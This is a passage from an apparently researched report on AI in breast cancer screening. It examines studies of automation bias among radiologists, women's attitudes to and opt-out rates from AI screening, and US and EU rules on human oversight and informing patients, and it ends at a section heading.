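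The two readers' misses can overlap much more when the second reader sees the first one's marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. In 368 readings of a breast with cancer, the first reader missed the cancer 52 times. The second reader also missed it in 32 of those 52 readings, but in only 13 of the 316 where the first reader had found it. If the errors had been independent, second readers would have missed about six of the 52. Hard cases explain part of the difference and the influence of the first reader's marks may explain the rest, but the experiment can't separate the two.

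Human readers also influence each other. In Scotland, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish examinations and found that second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did. Pairs that agreed more did not find noticeably fewer cancers, but the researchers had no data on interval cancers, where cancers missed by both readers would appear. A fair comparison for AI is therefore a pair of human readers who already influence each other somewhat.

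### What happens when the AI is wrong

Early evidence of automation bias in mammography comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

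| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America warned in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that wrong advice could harm performance "at every level of expertise". The study does not establish how large the harm would be in real screening. It used no actual AI, the researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and a wrong category is not always a missed cancer. Correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop is not measured against unaided reading.

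Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real AI product. Ten readers from the UK programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The same readers did better with AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on one of these without AI, but only two did with it. The AI gave its marks low scores, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

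A simpler explanation for both results is that the readers may have become less willing to recall women by the second round, when everyone used AI. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the AI showed. The eye-tracking gives some support for automation bias, because readers' eyes paused less often on the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 pauses a second against 0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also reports that their eye movements did not change when the AI was right. But these differences are tiny, and the sample was 10 people.

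Radiologists can look at less of a mammogram without becoming less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area of the cancer. Their overall accuracy improved. Looking at less of the breast probably helps when the AI marks the right spot but hurts when it marks nothing.

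Two radiologists and a consensus meeting may not be enough to correct for this. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested the full process on 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and later with everyone able to see its result. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Individual readers changed their verdict between rounds from suspicious to clear 168 times, and from clear to suspicious six times.

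The experiment shows that two readers and a consensus meeting can all shift toward the AI's assessment. It doesn't show that AI support lowers detection in practice, because the cancer-rich set had made these readers unusually suspicious, while the AI's threshold suited ordinary screening. In ordinary screening years earlier, radiologists had found only 61% of the same cancers, at a specificity of 98%. Trials such as MASAI suggest that AI support raises detection.

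The radiologists in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues deferred less to the AI than Dratsch's did. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a colleague, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Preparation may explain some of the difference between the studies, since these radiologists had read a summary of the AI's common failures, whereas Dratsch's had just seen it get 10 out of 10 right.

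Radiologists may become less sceptical of AI as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports on a large hospital system where radiologists use AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they agreed with it 97% of the time. Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the alarms were usually right or because they stopped checking so carefully, and the data fit either explanation.

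### Can the design protect a radiologist's judgement?

Having radiologists read a mammogram before they see the AI's result may not protect against its mistakes if they can then change their reading. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first, and changed a correct reading to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%) when they read first.

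What seems to matter is whether the unaided verdict still counts afterwards, as it did in GEMINI. A programme could let radiologists see the AI's result once they have recorded a first verdict, and send any disagreement between the two to arbitration. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends noting every disagreement, so that a department learns where its own AI fails. (Pesapane led the Milan experiment.)

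Showing the AI's marks only on request is a weaker protection. The Scottish second readers could choose whether to look at a colleague's opinion, and their agreement with it still varied with the colleague's seniority. This evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded who had looked. Radiologists might also ask for the marks mostly in difficult cases, where wrong advice could be hardest to resist.

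In Milan, radiologists followed the AI's wrong advice about half as often, at 18% and 17%, when they also saw a heatmap of the areas that led to its recommendation. The heatmap round apparently came last, so familiarity with the mammograms could explain some of the improvement. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

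Another approach is to show how reliable each AI result is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that researchers presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. It sorts results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, with no significant difference in specificity.

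Those gains are large, but the test was very different from ordinary screening. About a third of the mammograms that unaided radiologists cleared came from women with cancer, whereas in screening the share is well under 1%. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the system needs larger studies. The system also encourages radiologists to trust the AI outside the uncertain zone, so they could still miss a cancer that the AI confidently missed.

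AI can also be used after readers have finished. Yao and Chae discuss a French study of AI as a safety net for mammograms already classed as normal or benign. The AI's result can't influence the earlier reading, but readers might take less care if they know the AI will check the mammograms afterward.

### When people dismiss a correct alarm

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* gives the most detailed count of correct alarms that people overruled. Working in pairs, 22 UK readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from past screening. They rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%), but also 93 alarms for women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

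Arbitrators had a clear chance to find the cancer in only some of the 93 women. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who saw nothing wrong at that spot were correct about the spot, though the woman had cancer. In another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In the rest, it had marked a cancer but also other areas, or had found only one of several cancers.

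Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the rejections. Arbitrators had them for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of all cases that went to arbitration with AI as the second reader. The AI did not use earlier images, so a radiologist who saw no change since the last screening had a reason to overrule it.

Arbitrators rejected most early signs of cancer, whether or not AI was one of the readers. The study's percentages imply that the first reader or the AI flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers, and that arbitrators recalled 12 of those women. With two human readers, 21 were flagged and eight recalled. Using AI roughly doubled the number of cancers flagged, but only four more women would have been recalled.

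Even perfect arbitrators could not have used every warning. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI flagged 25% of future interval cancers, but marked the precise location in only 58% of those. The AI therefore flagged and correctly located about one in seven interval cancers.

Distrust of machines explains at most part of why radiologists dismiss correct AI alarms. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 correct alarms from the AI and none from a radiologist, but in six of the 13 cases they did not know whether the AI or a radiologist had raised the alarm. Most of the cancers were small or subtle. In the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, radiologists at consensus meetings also gave too little weight to some correct AI flags. The researchers think they may have underestimated the benefit of AI as a result, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust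 mammography AI software?*.

To help arbitrators miss fewer of these cancers, programmes could send the AI's most confident alarms straight to recall, or show arbitrators a score and a type of finding for each mark. Accepting every alarm would recall many women without cancer, since the UK arbitrators rejected about 25 false alarms for each correct one they dismissed. Programmes could instead invite some women whose alarms were dismissed back early, because in Norway, women whose mammograms a consensus meeting had dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared.

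### Will radiologists lose the skill to check?

Skill at least partly protects radiologists against bad advice from AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which misleading AI estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation remained about as accurate. If working with AI eroded that skill, radiologists would become worse at catching the AI's errors just as screening programmes came to rely more on radiologists to catch them.

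The direct evidence that using AI weakens doctors' own detection skills comes from colonoscopy, not mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites one Polish study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had started using AI. The study compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed.

For mammography, loss of skill is still conjecture. It is plausible with triage in which nobody reads the lowest-risk mammograms, because radiologists would see far fewer normal ones. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features* points out that inexperienced readers find normal mammograms hard to judge. But *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, an Australian pilot with 35 readers, found that those who read more mammograms each week did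 not have better specificity.

Triage could affect radiologists sooner by changing how often they see a cancer. The rarer something is, the more often people searching for it miss it, as the Harvard professor Jeremy Wolfe explains in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If AI removed half the normal mammograms, cancers would be about twice as common among the rest, which should if anything make radiologists more alert. A radiologist assigned only the low-risk mammograms would see cancers less often and be more likely to miss them.

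### Which arrangements give women a real check?

One radiologist plus AI can provide the human check women describe if the radiologist decides without seeing the AI's result. If the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist may still spot it and can send the case to arbitration.

AI support for two radiologists was a favourite among women in Grampian and Australia, partly because it keeps both radiologists. But if both see the same AI result, they may both miss what the AI misses, as in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. A programme could avoid this by letting only one of them use the AI. Each woman would then get one human opinion with AI and one without, but this would save little work.

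Triage to one reader, as in MASAI, guarantees that a person looks at every mammogram, but not that the person judges it independently. Out of 10,000 mammograms at Australian cancer rates, the 9,000 scored lowest by MASAI's version of the AI would contain about eight of the cancers radiologists now find. An ordinary set of 9,000 would contain 54. The reader also knows that the AI scored these women as low-risk. That may be partly why radiologists in the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues read mammograms tagged "normal" so much faster than the others, although normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway. MASAI's interval cancer results are reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but they don't show how many of the AI's misses the single reader caught.

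If AI clears women by itself and radiologists review only those it flags for recall, the review gives mostly the appearance of oversight. Radiologists would be checking for false alarms, which they already catch fairly well. Nobody would be looking for cancers the AI had missed, the error that most worried women in the English focus groups.

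## Would women skip screening if AI read their mammograms?

Probably very few women would skip screening as long as a radiologist still read every mammogram. When women in Sweden and the UK learned that their screening was part of an AI study, about one in 200 or fewer opted out. A model based on survey data estimated that AI could cut participation by up to 22%, but it did not compare screening with AI to screening without it. We don't know how many women would stay away if AI read mammograms alone, because the women in the Swedish and UK studies all had a human reader.

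### What the Australian experiment predicted

In the Australian choice experiment, Pearce and colleagues asked 802 women eight times to pick the better of two AI screening programmes, and each time asked whether they would attend the one they picked. Of these women, 57% said yes every time and 12% said no every time. On average, the women turned down 1.9 of their eight picks.

These answers don't show how many women AI would put off. The survey had no AI-free programme for comparison, and a third of the sample had never been screened. Some of those women would presumably have turned down any programme. The women may also have overestimated their own attendance. They said yes to about three-quarters of the programmes, but fewer than half of eligible Australian women take part in screening, according to Pearce's *Australian women are wary of AI being used in breast cancer screening*.

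The researchers also predicted attendance indirectly, from the weight women gave each feature of a programme. They did this only for the 531 women who had been screened before, because they wanted to estimate changes in behaviour.

| Programme | Compared with | Predicted uptake |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist plus AI | Two radiologists with AI support | 5.3% lower |
| AI more accurate than 62% of radiologists | AI more accurate than all radiologists | 21.9% lower |
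| Local AI that represents all women | International AI that represents most women | 18.1% higher |

The 5.3% figure is the most relevant to programmes that want to replace a radiologist. But the comparison is with two radiologists who both use AI, rather than with ordinary double reading, so the figure leaves out any women whom AI support itself would put off or attract.

### Does the 22% figure hold up?

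The 21.9% appears in the abstract as a warning that AI introduced against women's preferences could reduce participation "by up to 22%". In her article for the public, Pearce writes that up to 22% of respondents reported they might be less likely to participate. But the figure is a modelled difference between two programmes that both use AI in place of one radiologist, not the share of respondents who reported this.

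The model also probably does not measure attendance. Pearce and colleagues compared each programme with a base case in which every weight was zero. Putting their published weights for all 802 women into the logit formula gives differences of about 7, 20 and 18 percentage points for the three rows of the table, close to the reported 5.3, 21.9 and 18.1. So the reported figures are probably percentage points, and "uptake" seems to mean the share of women who would choose a programme over the base case.

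If so, the base case, with every weight at zero, would be a strange programme with two radiologists, instant results and an AI that is not more accurate than any radiologist. Rejecting that programme is not the same as skipping screening.

The 62% figure is also a problem because the least accurate AI that women saw in the survey was better than 75% of radiologists. Below that, the model's predictions extend their preferences in a straight line. In the same reconstruction, 68% of women choose the programme when the AI beats all radiologists, 55% when it beats 75% and 48% when it beats 62%. About a third of the predicted fall therefore comes from a range of accuracy that the survey didn't cover, where women might have reacted more strongly or hardly at all.

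Pearce and colleagues took the 62% from a 2019 paper and treated it as AI's current accuracy, but AI has improved since then. In the UK study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's AI found more cancers than the first human reader, though that does not show what share of individual radiologists it would beat. The comparison's other option, an AI better than every radiologist, is also unrealistic because a screening programme might never get one.

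The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that women who have been screened before care a good deal about how accurate the AI is and who owns it. It can't show how many of them would stop attending.

### Does it matter what women hear about AI?

A larger Australian experiment tested whether information changes women's choices. Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, asked 2,063 women aged 40 to 74 to choose between screening services. All read standard information about AI, and a randomly chosen group also read about its potential benefits.

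The extra information strengthened women's preference for a radiologist and AI together over two radiologists. Monash University also reports in its summary that women who read the information were less likely to avoid screening.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier Australian discussion groups. But the extra information covered only benefits, so the result shows what happens when a programme promotes AI. Saying in a questionnaire that you would avoid screening also takes much less thought than ignoring a real invitation.

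Researchers in the UK are running a similar experiment. The University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI* reports early findings that women prefer AI to be part of the decision rather than replace people, and that how programmes use AI could significantly affect uptake. The women valued finding more cancers and getting results sooner, while false alarms and overdiagnosis had little influence on their choices.

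A programme could test the effect on attendance directly by mentioning AI in a random half of its invitations and comparing how many women in each half attend. For the test to be valid, the AI would have to be in use for both halves or neither, and the programme would need to decide whether it was fair to leave half the women uninformed.

### How many women opted out of AI studies?

Three studies told women about the AI, let them refuse it and counted those who did.

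| Study | Opted out | Women attending | Share | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 172 | 106,106 | 0.16% | Decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 93 | 17,421 | 0.5% | Gave an extra check after two human readers |
| Google's AI, London | 43 | About 10,900 | 0.4% | Ran in the background without affecting anyone's care |

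MASAI is the most informative study, because the AI could reduce the number of people who read a woman's mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the invitation letters and text reminders mentioned the study and linked to details online. A woman who did not want to take part had to say so when she came for screening, and then got ordinary double reading.

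In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues sent women an amended invitation letter with an information sheet, answers to common questions and instructions for opting out. Two people still read every mammogram, so women had less reason to object than in MASAI, yet the opt-out rate was about three times as high. The difference may have more to do with how clearly each programme told women about the study and how easily women could refuse than with what women thought of AI.

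Women sounded less willing in a Norwegian survey by Holen and colleagues, in which 64% of respondents were willing to join a study of AI support and 55% a study of triage, according to Radiology Business. Part of the gap probably arises because the Norwegian women had to say whether they would join, while the Swedish women were included unless they objected. Some of the Swedish women won't have read the letter closely, and others may have been reluctant to object at the appointment.

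A low opt-out rate shows that few women minded enough to object, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone approved. The women in MASAI were also told about a trial in which they had an even chance of having their mammograms read without AI. Women might feel differently about a permanent change to the screening programme.

The more serious gap is that all three studies counted only women who attended screening. Women who read about the AI in their invitation and stayed at home are missing from both the opt-outs and the total. On the other hand, women who refused AI in these studies could still be screened in the usual way. Some of them would probably have accepted AI if the alternative had been to miss screening.

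Other studies provide even less evidence of women's willingness. In the German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologists, not the women, decided when to use the AI. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD, the ethics authority waived individual written consent, so its 55,581 participants can't be counted as having agreed to AI.

### Has attendance changed where programmes use AI?

No one seems to have published a comparison of attendance before and after a programme introduced AI. The Danish before-and-after results measure cancers found per 1,000 women screened, so they leave out women who stopped coming.

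The Stockholm hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD invites 80,000 women a year, and 75–80% attend, according to Healthcare in Europe. Attendance is healthy at a hospital known for testing AI, but without an earlier figure there is no way to tell whether AI affected it. A one-point fall would mean 800 fewer women a year, but the five-point range is too wide to reveal it.

Even a good before-and-after comparison would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects attendance. In Scotland, for example, de Vries and colleagues point to pandemic delays that lengthened the time between screenings. Comparing sites that adopt AI with similar sites that haven't yet would be more convincing, but only if women at the AI sites knew about it. Otherwise, unchanged attendance wouldn't show whether they accepted it.

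### Women who paid for AI

In the United States, some women have paid extra for AI in their mammography screening. RadNet, a company that runs imaging centres, offered an AI programme at 10 practices for an additional charge. Over 12 months, 747,604 women had screening mammograms at these practices, according to RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024). About 36% enrolled in the programme at $40 each, according to Radiology Business' *Women who pay for mammography AI see higher cancer detection rates* (2024), which works out to roughly 269,000 women.

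The women who paid $40 had their mammogram read by a radiologist as usual and analysed by AI, and in some cases a second radiologist reviewed it. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so some of these women were paying for an extra human reader as well as AI. The enrolment figures don't show which they valued more.

Paying for AI is stronger evidence of demand than choosing it in a survey. In the Dallas survey, 71% of women chose AI as a second reader, about twice the 36% of RadNet's patients who paid $40 for AI. But the patients who didn't pay did not necessarily reject AI. Some may not have had $40 to spare, or may have thought that a clinic should include a useful check in the price.

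The women who paid also differed from those who didn't. DocWire News' *AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening Improves Recall Imaging, Diagnosis Rates* reports that screening found 5.95 cancers per 1,000 women who paid to enrol in the AI programme and 4.15 per 1,000 who did not, a difference of 43%. The researchers attributed about half of this difference to the AI programme and the rest to higher-risk women being more likely to enrol.

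RadNet's programme shows that many women who can afford it want AI in addition to a radiologist. It doesn't show whether AI attracts women to screening or keeps them away, because all of the women had come for a mammogram anyway. It also provides no evidence on AI alone, which RadNet was not selling.

### What would a small fall in attendance cost?

AI can help only the women who attend screening, so a fall in attendance could cancel some or all of its benefit. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with 10,000 women who now attend and 50 cancers found by two radiologists, the rate in MASAI's comparison group. It then applies the gain in detection from three studies and assumes that some women stay away because of the AI, and that they have the same risk of cancer as those who still attend.

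| Source of the gain | Cancers found if all attend | If 1% stay away | If 5% stay away | If 10% stay away | Fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 64.0 | 63.4 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 22% |
| GEMINI's main workflow, partly simulated | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 49.7 | 9% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI | 52.2 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 47.0 | 4% |

If AI raises detection by a proportion *g*, a fall in attendance of *g* / (1 + *g*) cancels the gain. A programme with MASAI's results could lose more than a fifth of the women who attend and still find as many cancers as before. The match with the Australian headline figure is a coincidence. If the gain were only 9%, the low end of MASAI's confidence interval, attendance could fall by about 8%.

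A much smaller drop in attendance would cancel the benefit for a programme that replaced one radiologist with AI and got ScreenTrustCAD's smaller gain of 2.2 cancers per 10,000 women. If attendance fell by the 5.3% that Pearce and colleagues predicted, the programme would find slightly fewer cancers than before. If only 0.5% of women stayed away, the highest opt-out rate in the three studies, the gain would shrink by about 0.3 cancers per 10,000 women.

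Counting every cancer equally overstates the benefit of AI, because some of the extra cancers it helps to find would have been found at the next screening or never caused harm. A stricter calculation for MASAI counts only the reduction in interval cancers, about two per 10,000 women, as a benefit, and counts every cancer that goes unfound because a woman skipped screening as a loss. By this measure, a fall in attendance of about 4% would cancel the benefit. MASAI did not establish that interval cancers fell at all, so the true break-even figure could be higher, or zero.

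The totals also don't show which women would skip screening. In the Australian experiment, women who had been screened before had about twice the odds of belonging to the "accuracy above all" group rather than the "AI averse" group. The women most likely to be put off by AI may therefore be those who already attend least, so a programme might keep most of its regular attenders but find it harder to reach other women.

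## Do the rules allow AI to read alone, and must women be told?

In the United States, federal rules require a doctor to interpret every mammogram, so AI can't read alone. Since September 2026, the European Union has allowed the sale of AI that clears some mammograms without a radiologist, but national guidelines determine whether screening programmes may use it. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of such systems, but it won't require a person to look at each woman's images or require programmes to tell women about the AI.

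### US rules require one doctor

The Mammography Quality Standards Act governs mammography clinics in the United States. Federal regulations in the eCFR define an interpreting physician as "a licensed physician who interprets mammograms" and meets further requirements. Under *§ 900.12 Quality standards*, this physician must have a state licence to practise medicine, and each report must name the physician who interpreted the mammogram. Software can't hold a medical licence, so AI can't take this physician's place. The rules don't require a second reader, so the law guarantees women like those in the Dallas survey only one human reader.

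The FDA separately decides which uses companies may sell mammography AI for. MammoScreen 4, for example, assists radiologists while they read mammograms. Decisions about a patient should not rest solely on its analysis, according to a copy of its FDA filing on Innolitics' website. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* quotes an earlier FDA order, which describes detection software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The FDA has also cleared software for triage, but in the US this usually means putting suspicious mammograms at the top of the radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads the rest.

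In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. But if it authorised a similar product for mammograms, the rule about interpreting physicians would still apply, so the mammography rules would also have to change before AI could read them alone.

A petition now asks the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. According to comments by the American College of Radiology (ACR), one condition is that companies sell only to sites with training programmes and users qualified to interpret the images without the software. The petition would therefore make AI easier to sell but would not remove the doctor.

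### Europe has approved AI that clears mammograms

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the EU. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara got the first CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining mammograms. The approval covers organised screening but not women with symptoms.

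This is triage with no human reader for the lowest-risk group, the arrangement that divided the Australian dialogue groups. In the earlier German PRAIM study, Vara's software tagged about six in ten mammograms as normal. If the approved version cleared the same share, about 5,900 of every 10,000 women would get a result without anyone looking at their images. The company could set a stricter threshold, which would leave more mammograms for radiologists to read.

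PRAIM is also the main study Vara cites in support of the approval. As The Next Web points out, radiologists in PRAIM still read every mammogram, so the study did not test the arrangement the company is now allowed to sell. Vara has not named the independent assessor that approved the product.

No programme has to adopt the new arrangement. Vara acknowledges that some screening guidelines do not yet permit it and does not expect programmes to switch immediately. But its software already runs in roughly half or more of Germany's screening programme (the company's figures vary), so a change in German guidelines could affect many women quickly.

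European law does not specify how many readers a mammogram needs. MedTech Dive describes reading by two radiologists as the standard of care in Europe, but that standard comes from national programmes and guidelines. The EU's 2013 radiation-protection directive requires a qualified health professional to take clinical responsibility for each medical X-ray, which includes evaluating the outcome. Interpreted strictly, this would require a professional to evaluate every mammogram, though a looser interpretation would let the professional take responsibility for a process in which AI evaluates some of them. Countries apply the directive through their own laws, so whether AI may read alone may differ between them.

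### What human oversight means in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats AI in medical devices such as Vara's as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

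The article requires two people to confirm a result only when AI identifies someone remotely from features such as the face. It contains no such rule for cancer screening. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require those people to review every result.

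None of this applies to mammography AI yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that companies can use to show they comply. Only one of these standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's continually updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

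The duties will cover products already on the market by August 2028 only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Many European screening programmes are public, so the 2030 deadline may apply to AI they buy before 2028.

Article 14 might never apply directly to mammography AI, because the Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers to drop this change or copy the duties into the law on medical devices. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

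### Which arrangements do guidelines support?

For now, guidelines matter more than the AI Act because they determine what most European programmes may do. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer, which produces the European guidelines, suggests AI support for two radiologists but advises against replacing them with a single radiologist supported by AI. The evidence for both recommendations is very uncertain.

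The advice against having a single radiologist read with AI support does not quite rule out one radiologist plus an AI that gives its own verdict. It applies more closely to the arrangement most women had in Sweden's MASAI trial, so MASAI's results are a good reason to review the advice.

Professional societies have gone somewhat further. The European Society of Breast Imaging sees potential for AI to at least partly replace one of the two readers, and Italian medical societies favour using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

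The UK is still gathering evidence. Its National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening, and the EDITH trial will test both replacement and triage, with at least one human reader for every woman. In Australia, the public BreastScreen programme was using two radiologists and no AI when Popic and colleagues held their discussions in 2022. Women in the Australian surveys were asked about possible changes that the programme had not endorsed.

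### Overseeing a system is not the same as looking at a mammogram

The people who oversee an AI system need to know whether it works properly across thousands of women. A woman who wants a person to read her mammogram wants to know that someone has looked for cancer in her images. Under triage, the overseers can know that the system works even when no person has looked at her mammogram.

In Vara's system, for example, a monitoring program called ATMON tracks each site's X-ray equipment, the AI's daily performance, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If any of these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the AI Act requires, and compares it to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots.

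Monitoring like this could catch a fault that no single radiologist would notice, such as a new X-ray machine shifting the AI's scores. It is much less likely to catch one missed cancer. If a programme finds 60 cancers per 10,000 women, that number typically varies by about eight by chance, so two extra misses would not stand out. Some of the missed cancers would appear later as interval cancers, too late for the monitoring to help those women.

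It is also unclear whether ATMON would satisfy Article 14, because software determines when control returns to people, while the Act requires people who can monitor the system themselves. A programme could probably solve this by giving a trained radiologist access to the monitoring data and the authority to stop the AI.

The requirement that people can override the AI "in any particular situation" is harder to interpret. It suggests that a person should look at each mammogram, because nobody can see a reason to reverse a clear result without opening the images. But the article requires this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate" and allows for different levels of autonomy, so checking samples and monitoring results may be enough. The duty does not yet apply, so courts have not had a chance to settle the question.

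The looser interpretation might satisfy the Australian women who were open to triage, but monitoring would not satisfy those who wanted a person to read every mammogram.

A radiologist may look at every image but follow the AI so closely that their reading adds little. Article 14 requires companies to help overseers stay aware of this tendency, called automation bias, but it does not require radiologists to record a verdict before they see the AI's.

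### Must programmes tell women?

The AI Act's duty to inform people about high-risk AI will not cover mammography. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when high-risk AI makes or assists decisions about them, but only for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list does not include AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

The Act's general transparency rules don't fill the gap. One requires companies to make clear when people are interacting with AI, but a woman having a mammogram doesn't interact with the AI, and the radiologist already knows it is there. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that diagnostic tools meant only for trained health professionals are exempt from this rule.

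EU data protection law may give women more protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, with stricter conditions for health data. If a clear result that no person has checked counts as such a decision, a programme would have to tell women about it and would need their explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Whether a clear result has a significant effect is debatable, but it plainly would for a woman whose cancer the AI missed. The restriction would be much harder to apply when a radiologist also judges the mammogram.

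US federal rules require a physician to read mammograms but do not require clinics to tell women about AI. States can add their own requirements. A 2025 Texas law requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, but not to ask their permission. Women in Dallas did not have this right to be told at the time of the survey.

### What women want to know and decide

In the 2023 Dallas survey by Ozcan and colleagues, 384 of 518 women (74.1%) thought consent was necessary before AI interpreted a mammogram. Many of these women still wanted AI to be used. Since 368 women preferred it as a second reader, at least 234 (45% of all respondents) must have wanted both AI and the chance to give permission.

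Women with a household or personal income above $99,000 had 0.39 times the odds of considering permission necessary, compared with women with lower incomes (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.71). If 80% of the lower-income women considered it necessary, about 61% of the higher-income women would. The survey doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that women with less money may have had more experience of institutions making decisions without them.

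It is easy for women to agree that they want to be asked, and the Dallas result doesn't show how many would have accepted a clear notice and the right to refuse. In the 2022 Norwegian survey by Holen and colleagues, women thought it important to be told about the use of AI. Some women in the Australian dialogue groups also wanted openness and a way to opt out, and some worried that unfamiliar technology could keep women from attending screening.

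Programmes testing AI have mostly notified women rather than asked for their consent. MASAI and Scotland's GEMINI study told women about the AI in the invitation and let them opt out, while Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD did not have to obtain individual written consent.

These studies had to follow research ethics rules. A programme that uses AI routinely may have no similar duty to send women a letter or offer them an alternative. Women could therefore have less choice once AI is routine than they had during the studies.

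### Individual consent or notice with an opt-out?

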